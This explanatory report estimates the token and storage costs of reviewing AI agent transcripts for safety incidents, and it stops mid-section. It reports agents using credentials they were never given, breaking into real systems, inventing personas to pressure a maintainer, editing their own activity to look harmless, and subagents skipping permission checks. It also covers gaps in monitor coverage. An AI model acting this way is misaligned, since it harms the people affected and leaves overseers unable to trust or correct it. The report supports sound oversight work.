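# Token costs and the practicality of reviewing full AI transcripts for safety incidents

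## What a transcript is and who reads it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no help from a person. The software that runs the agent keeps a written record of each run, called a transcript (some sources say "trajectory", "trace" or "log"). Developers and government testers search transcripts for safety incidents, such as an agent breaking into a computer system without permission. Transcripts are long and numerous, and very few contain an incident, so reading them thoroughly is expensive and usually finds nothing.

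Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also counts the data that software attaches during the attempt, such as timestamps, token counts and error codes, as part of the transcript.

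### One run, step by step

In an invented example, a shop's sales report came out empty last night, and a manager asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. The transcript opens with standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the agent may use, and the manager's request, none of which the agent wrote. The agent then writes some chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts or answers. Next it makes a tool call, which is a request to run a command, open a page or act on another system. In this case it asks to open the program that builds the report, and the program's whole text is added to the transcript as the tool result. The agent reasons again and runs the program, which returns an error log showing that the database rejected the program's password.

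The agent then starts a subagent, a second agent that takes on part of the job, and has it search the shared folders for database settings. The subagent's instructions, reasoning and tool calls go into a separate log. Only a short summary returns to the main transcript, including a mention of a settings file with an administrator's password. The agent decides to use this password, runs the program and gets a full table of sales. In its final answer, probably the only part the manager reads, the agent explains that the old login had stopped working and the report is fine again.

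| Step | What the main transcript gains | Tokens from the agent | Tokens from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Instructions, tool descriptions, request | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | Reasoning, call to open the program; its text | 200 | 4,000 |
| 2 | Reasoning, call to run it; error log | 200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | Reasoning, request to the subagent; its summary | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | Reasoning, call with the administrator's password; sales table | 300 | 1,700 |
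| 5 | Final answer | 100 | 0 |

The counts are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and they add up to 12,100 tokens. The subagent's log might hold another 15,000 and is easy to overlook. OpenAI's tracing tool, for example, lists a subagent's calls under the subagent and leaves them out of the main agent's token count. A reviewer who opened only the main record of this run would not learn how the subagent came across the password or what else it opened on the way.

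What a transcript contains also depends on who holds it. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic charge users for their closed models' reasoning but do not show it to them. A customer's copy of a transcript can therefore lack the chain of thought that the developer's copy contains.

### Tokens, and why agents get through so many

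A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers price usage by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token with about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, so the main transcript above is roughly 9,000 words long. Input tokens are the text a model receives in a call, and output tokens are the text it generates, including its reasoning. In the sample record in OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, 200 of the 900 output tokens are reasoning.

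An agent calls its model once per step, and each call normally includes the whole history so far. In the invented run, the first call has 3,000 input tokens and the fifth has 12,000. The five calls together have 41,600 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, but the transcript is only 12,100 tokens long. In general, if every step adds *k* tokens, then after *n* steps the transcript is *nk* tokens long and the total input is about *kn*²/2, so doubling the number of steps doubles the length of the transcript and roughly quadruples the input.

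In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that an agent consumed about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mostly because of repeated input. They call the growth exponential, but resending the full history with each call gives something closer to quadratic growth. The 1,200 figure reflects all the text that models processed during the work, whereas a reviewer can read the finished record once. Estimates of review costs should therefore start from the length of the transcript, which is much smaller than the agent's token total.

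Even when its text is counted only once, an agent's transcript is much longer than most chats. A chat consists mainly of what the two parties typed, while an agent's transcript also includes whole files, web pages and error logs. In the invented run, 92% of the text came from outside the agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, collected 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting hacking puzzles. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* compares the length of many of them to an entire novel. The fuller case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, gives a lower figure of at least 10,000 words for many of them.

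Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have since taken on longer jobs. In one run that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. The agent's software compacted the history twice during that run, replacing older text with a summary to make room. A complete record has to keep the text that compaction removed. Transcripts are getting longer. AISI reported in 2026, from 289 software and hacking tasks, that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose with the time the task takes a person. The length of any single run is still hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that two runs at the same task could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens.

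### What counts as a safety incident

A safety incident is an event in which a model's behaviour, or someone's use of it, caused or could have caused serious harm. In cases of misuse, a person wants the harm and uses a model to help cause it, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write fake messages from a bank. In other cases, the model takes a harmful action that nobody requested. In the invented example, the manager wanted a report, and the agent borrowed an administrator's password that could have let it alter or delete every record in the shop's database.

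A real example came in July 2026. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times on several models with open internet access, and in ten of the runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and, without being told to deceive anyone, invented several people online to press its maintainer into accepting the code.

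Misuse and harmful action by a model leave different traces, and either may show only in the full transcript. A person can build up to a harmful request over several turns that are each innocent alone, which is why Dubois and colleagues list some warning signs that apply to a whole conversation rather than a single message. A model's final answer can be true, as "The report is fine again" is, and still be a poor guide to what the model did. When someone publicly challenged the AISI agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A later visitor to the page would have found the edited version, but the transcript has the original and the edit, in order.

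The people affected by an incident may not notice it either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic reached two of the three, and neither had detected the intrusion. They also could not have known what the model was reasoning as it worked. Mythos 5 wrote at one point that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that its surroundings were simulated and published it. Anthropic later showed the tool results from that run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its chain of thought in about 1% of actions. A reviewer needs both the raw tool results and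 the reasoning to see that mismatch.

Even a full transcript has gaps. It records text, which can differ from the state of the world. Anthropic's guide notes that an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. Models also do not write down everything that influences them. Some incidents spread over several transcripts. In the AISI case, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI's first warning came from a network alert about data leaving a test machine, not from a transcript. Staff then used automated scanning and expert reading of the transcripts to find out how far the activity had gone.

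### Four readers and two times of reading

The simplest reader is a fixed rule, such as a search for certain words. Rules are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they miss anything worded differently. Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which a model had refused its task. The search found a few, but reading by hand revealed clear refusals that contained none of those words. Rules can also flag harmless runs. A search for "password" would flag the shop's agent, but also every agent that had helped someone reset a password.

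A classifier assigns a score or label to all or part of a transcript without writing any analysis. It is usually a small model trained for the purpose. The smallest kind, a probe, works on a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) instead of the text itself.

A model reader is a general language model prompted to read a transcript and judge it, for example on whether the agent used access that nobody had given it. It can follow events across many steps and explain its verdict. It can also make kinds of mistakes that a rule cannot. Dubois and colleagues warn that model readers sometimes report content that is plainly not in the transcript, and advise making them cite the passage. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, used model readers to look for agents cheating on tests because it judged manual review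 of every transcript infeasible.

People are the fourth reader, and usually the last. Developers calibrate the other readers against human judgement, which is slow and expensive. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an arrangement for AI companies in which a monitor flags suspicious transcripts and human reviewers decide whether the activity is a real concern and what to do about it. "Monitor" here means any automated system that flags suspicious transcripts, whether it uses rules, a classifier or a model reader.

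A monitor can check actions before they run and stop the ones it flags (live blocking), or examine the transcript after the agent has acted (offline review). In the shop's case, a live monitor would have to judge the fourth tool call from the text up to that point, while the agent waits. An offline monitor could also use the rest of the record and the subagent's log, but the agent would already have used the password.

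### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a real incident. Its monitor examines 80,000 of the transcripts, with the following results (all numbers are invented).

| | Real incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined and flagged | 12 | 800 | 812 |
| Examined, not flagged | 4 | 79,184 | 79,188 |
| Never examined | 4 | 19,996 | 20,000 |

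Coverage is the share of all transcripts that the monitor examines, here 80%. Recall is the share of real incidents that it flags. The monitor flagged 12 of the 16 incidents in the transcripts it examined, a recall of 75%, but recall falls to 60% when measured against all 20 incidents in the developer's transcripts. A published recall figure means little without the coverage figure, so GovAI asks companies to report what fraction of their models' output they monitor.

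The monitor flags 800 of the 79,984 harmless transcripts, a false positive rate of 1%. Because incidents are rare, precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are real incidents, is only 12 out of 812, or about 1.5%. Human reviewers would therefore open about 67 harmless transcripts for each incident they found. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while still finding the same 12 incidents would leave about 80 false alarms and raise precision to 13%. Overall accuracy is useless here because a monitor that never flagged anything would still classify 99.98% of transcripts correctly.

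Real incidents can be even rarer. Anthropic's July review counted six runs with an intrusion among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Misuse is harder to count. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't measure safety incidents because it covers breaches of any of its terms, including its rules on supported regions. Recall, the share of real incidents that a review catches, is the least certain quantity because in practice nobody has a complete list of real incidents.

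Assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and an average of 10,000 words per transcript, one person would need about 4,260 hours, or two years of full-time work, to read AISI's 6,390 transcripts. Anthropic's search later in 2026 covered about 481 million transcripts, some 75,000 times as many. People cannot read that much, so a developer has to choose which parts to examine, who or what should read them, and whether to read them before the agent acts or after, and how soon after.

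## What it costs a language model to read a transcript

A model reader's bill depends on how much new text it reads, how much text it rereads from a cache, and how much it writes. OpenAI calculates a charge by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results. A review that goes over the transcript several times pays that sum for every pass:

cost = passes × (new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price)

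Cached input is text that the provider has processed for a recent call and stored, so the provider charges less when a later call includes the same text. The output includes the reader's reasoning as well as its verdict.

We can first apply the formula to AISI's 6,390 hacking transcripts, which would take one person about two years to read. If they average 10,000 words, they total about 85 million tokens. For non-urgent work, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Having it read each transcript once and write a 500-token verdict would cost about $400.

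### Prices in late 2026

The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens for an expensive, a mid-priced and a cheap model from each of three developers. These prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's price list. The last row is an open-weight model. Its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes the model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The prices in that row are a hosting company's, from Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

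| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Batch input | Batch output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
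| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 | 0.075 | 7.50 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.03 | 2.50 | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Doubleword) | 1.32 | 0.13 | 3.96 | 0.66 | 1.98 |

The Carbon prices took effect on 1 December, when a half-price promotion ended. The standard prices for Luna are from an early November version of OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

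Batch prices are half the standard rate for every model in the table, but the provider may take hours to return results. Offline review can tolerate that delay, while live monitoring can't and is therefore charged the standard rate.

Most providers also charge for putting text into the cache. On Fable 5.2, this costs $10 per million tokens to keep the text available for five minutes, or $16 for an hour. On Astra, OpenAI charges $10 for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours. Google will introduce a similar charge for some Gemini 4 models in January 2027.

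Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same text. Anthropic warns that its models from Opus 4.7 onward may use up to 35% more than earlier ones. The same transcript can therefore cost different amounts to read on two models with the same price per token. The calculations below nevertheless use one token count for every model.

### A run of 200 turns

Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 does a fairly long coding job that takes 200 turns, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, 1,500 from tools and 500 from the agent. The finished transcript has 400,000 tokens, or about 300,000 words.

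The agent rereads its history at every turn. That history is 2,000 tokens long at the second turn, 4,000 at the third and 398,000 at the last. Over all the turns, the agent rereads about 39.8 million tokens, almost all of them cached.

| Charge | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading cached history | 39.8 million | $0.20 | $7.96 |
| Writing new text to the cache | 400,000 | $10.00 | $4.00 |
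| Agent's output | 100,000 | $40.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | | | $15.96 |

The agent's output appears twice in this bill, once when the agent generates it and again when it enters the cache as part of the history. Without caching, the same run would cost about $325.

Most of the input to real agents seems to be cached text. Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, lists a cache-hit rate of 96% on its page *GPT-6 Astra*. In this simple model, the cached share of input tokens after *n* turns is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so if Vercel's figure is also a share of input tokens, it matches a run of about 49 turns. For 200 turns the share is 99%.

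If the review happens after the run ends, the reviewing model has to read each token only once. At the batch price, Fable 5.2 reads the 400,000 tokens for $1.60. Writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict adds $0.10, for a total of $1.70, or 11% of the cost of the agent's run. With a model whose standard input price is $1 per million tokens, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the same review costs about $0.21 in batch.

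An even cheaper way to get Fable 5.2's opinion of the run is to add a question at the end while the history is still in the cache. Rereading the history then costs $0.08, and a 5,000-token answer at the standard price costs $0.20. But the model answers as the agent that has just done the work, with all of the run's instructions still in its context, so this is a poor substitute for a separate reader.

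Checking every action is far more expensive. A monitor on Fable 5.2 that is given the whole preceding context before each action has to reread the same growing history as the agent. Before any output, this costs $7.96 for cached reads and $4.00 for cache writes. Verdicts of 100 tokens each bring the total to $12.76, or 80% of the agent's cost, and verdicts of 500 tokens bring it to $16, the same as the agent's.

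Showing the monitor less context doesn't necessarily reduce the cost. Cached text can be reused only if everything before it is unchanged, and a window that slides along the transcript starts at a different point each time. If the monitor read only the last ten turns at every step, it would read about 3.9 million tokens at the uncached price and cost $31, not counting output. Checking the full context every tenth turn would cost about $5, provided that ten turns take less than the five minutes the cache lasts, but up to nine actions would go ahead between checks.

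### Review cost as a share of agent cost

The price of a review means little without the price of the run being reviewed. A developer that can afford $1.70 per review today may run ten times as many agents next year, which would multiply its review bill by ten. The ratio of review cost to agent cost stays the same if the number of agents grows or every price falls by half, so it shows how much review adds to the cost of running agents.

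The ratio can be written out. Suppose a run has *n* turns, and let *w*, *r* and *o* be the agent's prices for cache writes, cached reads and output, and *f* the share of the transcript that the agent wrote. Per million tokens of finished transcript, the agent costs about

*w* + *nr*/2 + *fo*

which for the example is 10 + 20 + 10 = $40. One batch reading costs the reader's input price plus a small amount for the verdict, here $4.25. The middle term, *nr*/2, grows with the number of turns, and nothing in the cost of reading the transcript once grows with it. Long runs are therefore cheaper to review in relative terms. A 50-turn run on the same assumptions costs about $2.50, and one batch reading with a 5,000-token verdict costs $0.50, or 20%.

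Short chats are at the far end of this scale. A single exchange with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 2.8 cents on Fable 5.2. Reviewing it in batch mode on the same model, with 1,000 tokens of instructions and a 100-token verdict, costs 1.2 cents, or 43% as much.

Price cuts on cached input can raise the ratio of reading cost to run cost, because agents use much more cached input than single-pass readers do. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list from August, lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 except on cached reads, which cost $1.00 per million tokens on Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1. The 200-turn run would cost about $50 on Fable 5 and $20 on Fable 5.1. One batch reading would cost $2.13 on either, so the ratio rises from 4% to 11%. The run and the reading both cost less on Fable 5.2 than on the other two models, and the ratio is still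 11%.

#### The reader's price

A developer can use different models for the agent and the reader. The next table shows the cost of one batch reading of the 400,000-token transcript, with 5,000 tokens of output, as a share of the agent's $15.96 cost.

| Reader | Cost | Share of agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.70 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $0.85 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.43 | 3% |
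| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $0.32 | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Doubleword) | $0.27 | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.21 | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.11 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.07 | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.02 | 0.1% |

The most expensive model costs 80 times as much as the cheapest. Price doesn't measure recall, and a model that misses most incidents is a poor choice even at two cents. But the price gap is wide enough that a reviewer could afford to have a cheap model read everything and an expensive one read only what the first flags. Low prices also make live checks more affordable. GPT-6 Luna could check each of the 200 actions against the full context for about $0.46, or 3% of the agent's cost.

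#### Reasoning effort

A reader that reasons for longer writes more tokens, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on most of these models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five settings for how much the model reasons, from low to max. If a Fable 5.2 reader used 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 5,000, the review would cost $2.60, and with 100,000 it would cost $3.60, or 23% of the agent's cost.

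For a single reading of a long transcript, effort affects the cost less than the choice of model does. It matters more for live checks, where the reader produces a verdict at every step. Using 1,000 tokens instead of 100 for each of the 200 verdicts would add $7.20 to the cost of the Fable 5.2 monitor.

Efficient reasoning also lowers costs more for agents than for models that read transcripts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's estimated cost per task was lower than that of earlier models, even though its tokens cost more, and that it did better in several evaluations with far fewer output tokens. Input accounts for 94% of the cost of the $1.70 review, so reducing the output would save little.

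#### Repeated passes

A developer may want several passes over a transcript, either to answer separate questions (such as whether the agent used access nobody gave it, or whether it misled the user) or to check whether repeated passes produce the same answer. Five independent batch passes on Fable 5.2 cost $8.50, more than half the cost of the run.

Caching can also reduce this cost. Anthropic's batch discount applies to cache prices, so the first pass could write the transcript to the cache for $2.00 and each later pass could reread it for $0.04. Adding $0.50 for five verdicts brings the total to about $2.70. This works only if the passes run close together, which isn't guaranteed in a batch job that may finish hours later. Putting all five questions into one prompt avoids the problem but divides the model's attention among them.

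#### Transcripts longer than the context window

A model's context window is the most text it can read in one call. The window is 1 million tokens for most current Claude models and 1.05 million for GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists 1 million for the V4 models.

If each action added 2,000 tokens, the record of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions would have about 3.8 million tokens. That would exceed all of these, so a reader would need to take it in at least four pieces. The input would cost about $15 at Fable 5.2's batch price. Splitting adds only a little to that, because each piece repeats the reader's instructions and the pieces overlap so that no event is cut in two.

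The larger problem with splitting a transcript is that the model sees only one piece at a time. If an agent finds a password in the first piece and uses it in the fourth, each piece may look harmless on its own. The developer can pass a summary from one piece to the next, but this helps only if the summary includes the password.

Under some price lists, splitting a transcript saves money well before it would fill the context window. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached text counts towards the limit. Reading the 400,000-token transcript whole costs $0.11, and reading it in five pieces costs about $0.02. The higher rate also applies to every live check against the full context after the first 50 turns of the example. Haiku 5.5 would cost about $2.10 for the run, compared with $0.46 for GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base prices. In October,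 OpenAI's *Flagship models* also had a column for long prompts, with input at double the usual price, but the November versions do not have it.

### From one run to a fleet

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 such agents a day, with transcripts of the assumed lengths. The agents would produce 40 billion tokens of transcript daily and cost about $580 million a year at list prices. The table covers only the cost of having models read the transcripts, not storage or the people who check what the models flag.

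| Arrangement | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 checks every action against the full context | $466 million |
| Fable 5.2 reads every finished transcript once | $62 million |
| GPT-6 Luna checks every action against the full context | $17 million |
| Sonnet 5.5 reads every finished transcript once | $16 million |
| GPT-6 Luna reads every finished transcript once | $0.8 million |

Anyone who can afford to run the agents can clearly afford to have some language model read every transcript. Using the best model for this is a serious expense, but it still costs only about a tenth as much as the agents. Checking every action with a top model comes close to doubling the bill.

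For about the same money, this developer could have a mid-range model read each transcript once or a very cheap model check every action as it happens. The choice depends on what each would catch, which prices don't measure.

In a real fleet, even runs of the same task vary widely in length, so a few very long ones may account for much of the text. A budget should use the mean transcript length, which can be much higher than the typical length.

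### Falling prices and growing volume

Token prices fell quickly but unevenly between late 2025 and late 2026. In October 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, $3 for Sonnet 4.5 and $1 for Haiku 4.5. A year later their successors cost $4, $2 and $0.10, though the new Haiku cost $0.50 for long prompts. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed its cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at $2 and $0.20, and by early November their successors cost half as much.

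Prices also go up. According to APIYI (2026), a reseller that quotes DeepSeek's price list, the input price of the small model DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from $0.14 to $0.22 in August 2026, and to $0.44 at busy times of day. Gemini 4 Carbon doubled in price when its promotion ended. A developer that plans its monitoring around the cheapest available price may later have to pay more.

Meanwhile, token volume has grown faster than most prices have fallen. Google (2025) reported in October 2025 that its models were processing 7 billion tokens a minute for customers using them directly through its API. That rose to 10 billion the next quarter and more than 16 billion the quarter after, according to Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that it was nearly 32 billion by October 2026, up 40% in three months. That is about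 4.6 times the rate a year earlier.

A single new model can now account for a large part of such traffic. Gemini 4 Neon came out on 18 November and had processed 100 trillion tokens by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That averages more than 4 billion tokens a minute, over half the rate at which all of Google's models together processed tokens for these customers in October 2025.

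Suppose a developer's transcripts grew as fast as Google's traffic, and the developer paid Anthropic's list prices to keep reading the same share of them. Its input bill would have changed as follows.

| Reader | Input price, Oct 2025 | Input price, Nov 2026 | New bill relative to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | $15.00 | $4.00 | 1.2 times |
| Sonnet | $3.00 | $2.00 | 3.0 times |
| Haiku, long prompts | $1.00 | $0.50 | 2.3 times |
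| Haiku, short prompts | $1.00 | $0.10 | 0.5 times |

Reviewing every transcript became cheaper only with the cheapest model and short prompts. If Opus 5.5 uses the full 35% more tokens for the same text, the first figure rises from 1.2 to 1.6.

These figures probably overstate the growth of the text that needs review. Google's count presumably includes the history that agents resend at each step, and longer runs resend more of it. In the 200-turn example, the models process about 40 million tokens, but the transcript is only 400,000 tokens long.

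Reading all 32 billion tokens a minute once with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the batch price, would cost about $2.5 billion a year. If 96% of those tokens are repeats, as Vercel's cache-hit rate might suggest, reading only the new text would cost about $100 million a year.

### What a developer pays for its own compute

An AI developer that reviews transcripts with its own model pays for chips, electricity and staff rather than the list price, which also has to cover research and profit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish what it costs them to serve a token, so the dollar figures above are exact for a customer but only a rough guide to what these developers would spend.

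Prices for open-weight models hint at what it costs to run a model, because a host pays nothing to develop them. Doubleword sells DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.09 per million input tokens, or $0.05 in batch, while DeepSeek charges $0.22 off-peak. If Doubleword isn't selling at a loss, it can run the model in batch for less than a quarter of what DeepSeek charges. V4 Flash is small, however, using 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. The large developers' best models may cost much more to run.

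Unknown profit margins matter less for the ratio. If a developer's costs are the same fraction of its list price for every kind of token, review by Fable 5.2 costs 11% of the run, whatever that fraction is. The ratio would change if margins differed between kinds of token. For example, a developer might sell cached reads close to cost and earn its profit on new input and output. Running its agents would then cost more, relative to reading the transcript once, than it would appear from list prices, and review would cost less than 11% of the run.

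The cost to the developer also depends on whether its chips would otherwise be in use. When every chip is busy, each review token replaces one that a customer would have bought or researchers would have used, so the list price is a fair measure of the loss. When chips are idle, the extra cost is little more than electricity. If review cost 11% as much as running the agents, it would take up about a tenth of the capacity that agents and review use together.

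Timing has a large effect on what providers charge. OpenAI takes 30% off for some background requests that can wait two hours and 40% off for those that can wait eight. It charges three times the standard rate for the fastest service on GPT-6.2 Astra, rising to six times in March 2027. DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak hours as off-peak. Offline review can run in the quiet hours, so it probably costs a developer even less than the batch price suggests. A live monitor has to run while the agents do, which is when demand for chips is likely to be highest.

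## Keeping the logs: storage, retention and privacy

Offline review can wait for quiet hours only if the transcript still exists by then. Keeping it costs very little. English text takes about one byte per character, or about four bytes per token, so the 400,000-token transcript of the 200-turn run takes about 1.6 megabytes. At an assumed but typical cloud storage price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month, storing it for a year costs less than a twentieth of a cent. Even having GPT-6 Luna read it, at two cents, costs more than 40 times as much.

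### What storage costs at scale

Assuming an average of 50,000 tokens per transcript, the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's 2026 search would contain about 24 trillion tokens, or 96 terabytes of text. Storing them would cost about $2,200 a month. Reading them once at batch prices would cost $1.2 million for input tokens with Luna and $96 million with Fable 5.2.

However, text is the cheapest part of the archive. The next table adds some other costs, and all its prices and quantities are assumptions.

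| Item | Assumption | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 96 terabytes at $0.023 per gigabyte | $2,200 |
| Search index | As large as the text, on faster disks at $0.10 per gigabyte | $9,600 |
| Screenshots | 25 half-megabyte images in a tenth of the transcripts | $13,800 |
| Access control | Two engineers at $300,000 a year each | $50,000 |
| Total | | $75,600 |

The index lets a reviewer find every transcript that mentions a particular server without paying a model to read them all. The engineers control who can open each transcript and record who does. The total cost is about $900,000 a year, still less than having the cheapest model read all the transcripts once.

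Software that logs every call in full saves the earlier text again each time, so the 200-turn run would take up about 160 megabytes instead of 1.6. Saving only the new text from each call avoids this.

The files that agents open vary too much in size for a single estimate. A developer can record a huge data set's location and checksum, a short code computed from its contents, instead of copying the data into the log. The checksum would later show whether a file had changed, but it couldn't restore a deleted one.

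### What a complete log has to include

A provider's servers receive instructions and tool results from the agent's software, and they generate the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They receive no information about what a command does on the user's machine except the text that comes back. If the software shortens a long result, or a program keeps running after the agent has finished, the provider's record is incomplete. A complete log also needs records from local tools, any text that compaction removed, and every subagent's transcript with a link to the agent that started it.

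The log should also cover the monitor's own activity, including when it ran, what it flagged and what reviewers decided. Without that record, a month with no flags could mean that nothing happened or that the monitor was off. At Anthropic, one setting left biological-weapons classifiers off for contractors' traffic for eleven months and also stopped the classifiers' flags from being recorded.

Missing transcripts are hard to notice because developers usually calculate coverage from the logs they have. A monitor that reads every logged transcript appears to have 100% coverage, even if many runs were never logged. Developers can check for this by comparing the number of tokens in the logs with the number the servers processed, after allowing for resent history. If the logs contain far fewer, some runs are missing.

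In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones. A developer can answer that question only for runs it has logged.

### The unlogged agents

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes an incident for which there was no log to read, according to a summary on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with offline monitoring. Because of old instructions, the agent started subagents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. Anthropic discovered the agents because one of the subagents deleted a large number of jobs, the programs running or waiting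 to run on the cluster.

Anthropic believes that the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The cluster's records might show what the subagent deleted, but not why. With a transcript, a reviewer could have checked which jobs the subagent thought were its own and whether its reasoning mentioned anyone else's.

The missing jobs were also easy to notice. If an unlogged agent had copied files instead, quite possibly nobody would have found out.

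According to rud.is, Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping the checks. The gap in the records was harder to close. Anthropic admits in its Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, that its offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of its most sensitive clusters (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which describes later changes, says that offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

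### Why developers can't keep everything

A log complete enough for investigators to explain an incident also contains everything the agent opened. In the shop example, the transcript contains sales figures and possibly the administrator's password. A hospital's transcripts would include patient records, and a law firm's would include its clients' secrets. Anyone who broke into the archive could read all of it. European data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data, so a developer can't store every transcript forever in case it becomes useful.

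Many businesses have dealt with this problem by contract. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts or outputs after it responds. It can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but it can't go back and look at requests together.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later models it judges similarly capable. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data.

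Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some harm becomes visible only across many requests. Its examples include state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A single request in an espionage campaign might look like routine system administration. The misuse of stolen passwords and access keys is a more everyday example. Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account against that customer, and rud.is reports that Anthropic caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

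By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

A 30-day limit protects customers' privacy, but some evidence is lost. If investigators learned of an attack 60 days after it ended, they would find only the parts that had already been flagged. Storage costs don't explain the limit. The developer in the earlier example, with 100,000 long runs a day, would produce 160 gigabytes of transcripts daily. At the assumed rate, keeping 30 days of transcripts would cost about $110 a month, and keeping six months would cost about $670 a month.

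### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the 30-day rule difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out their objections:

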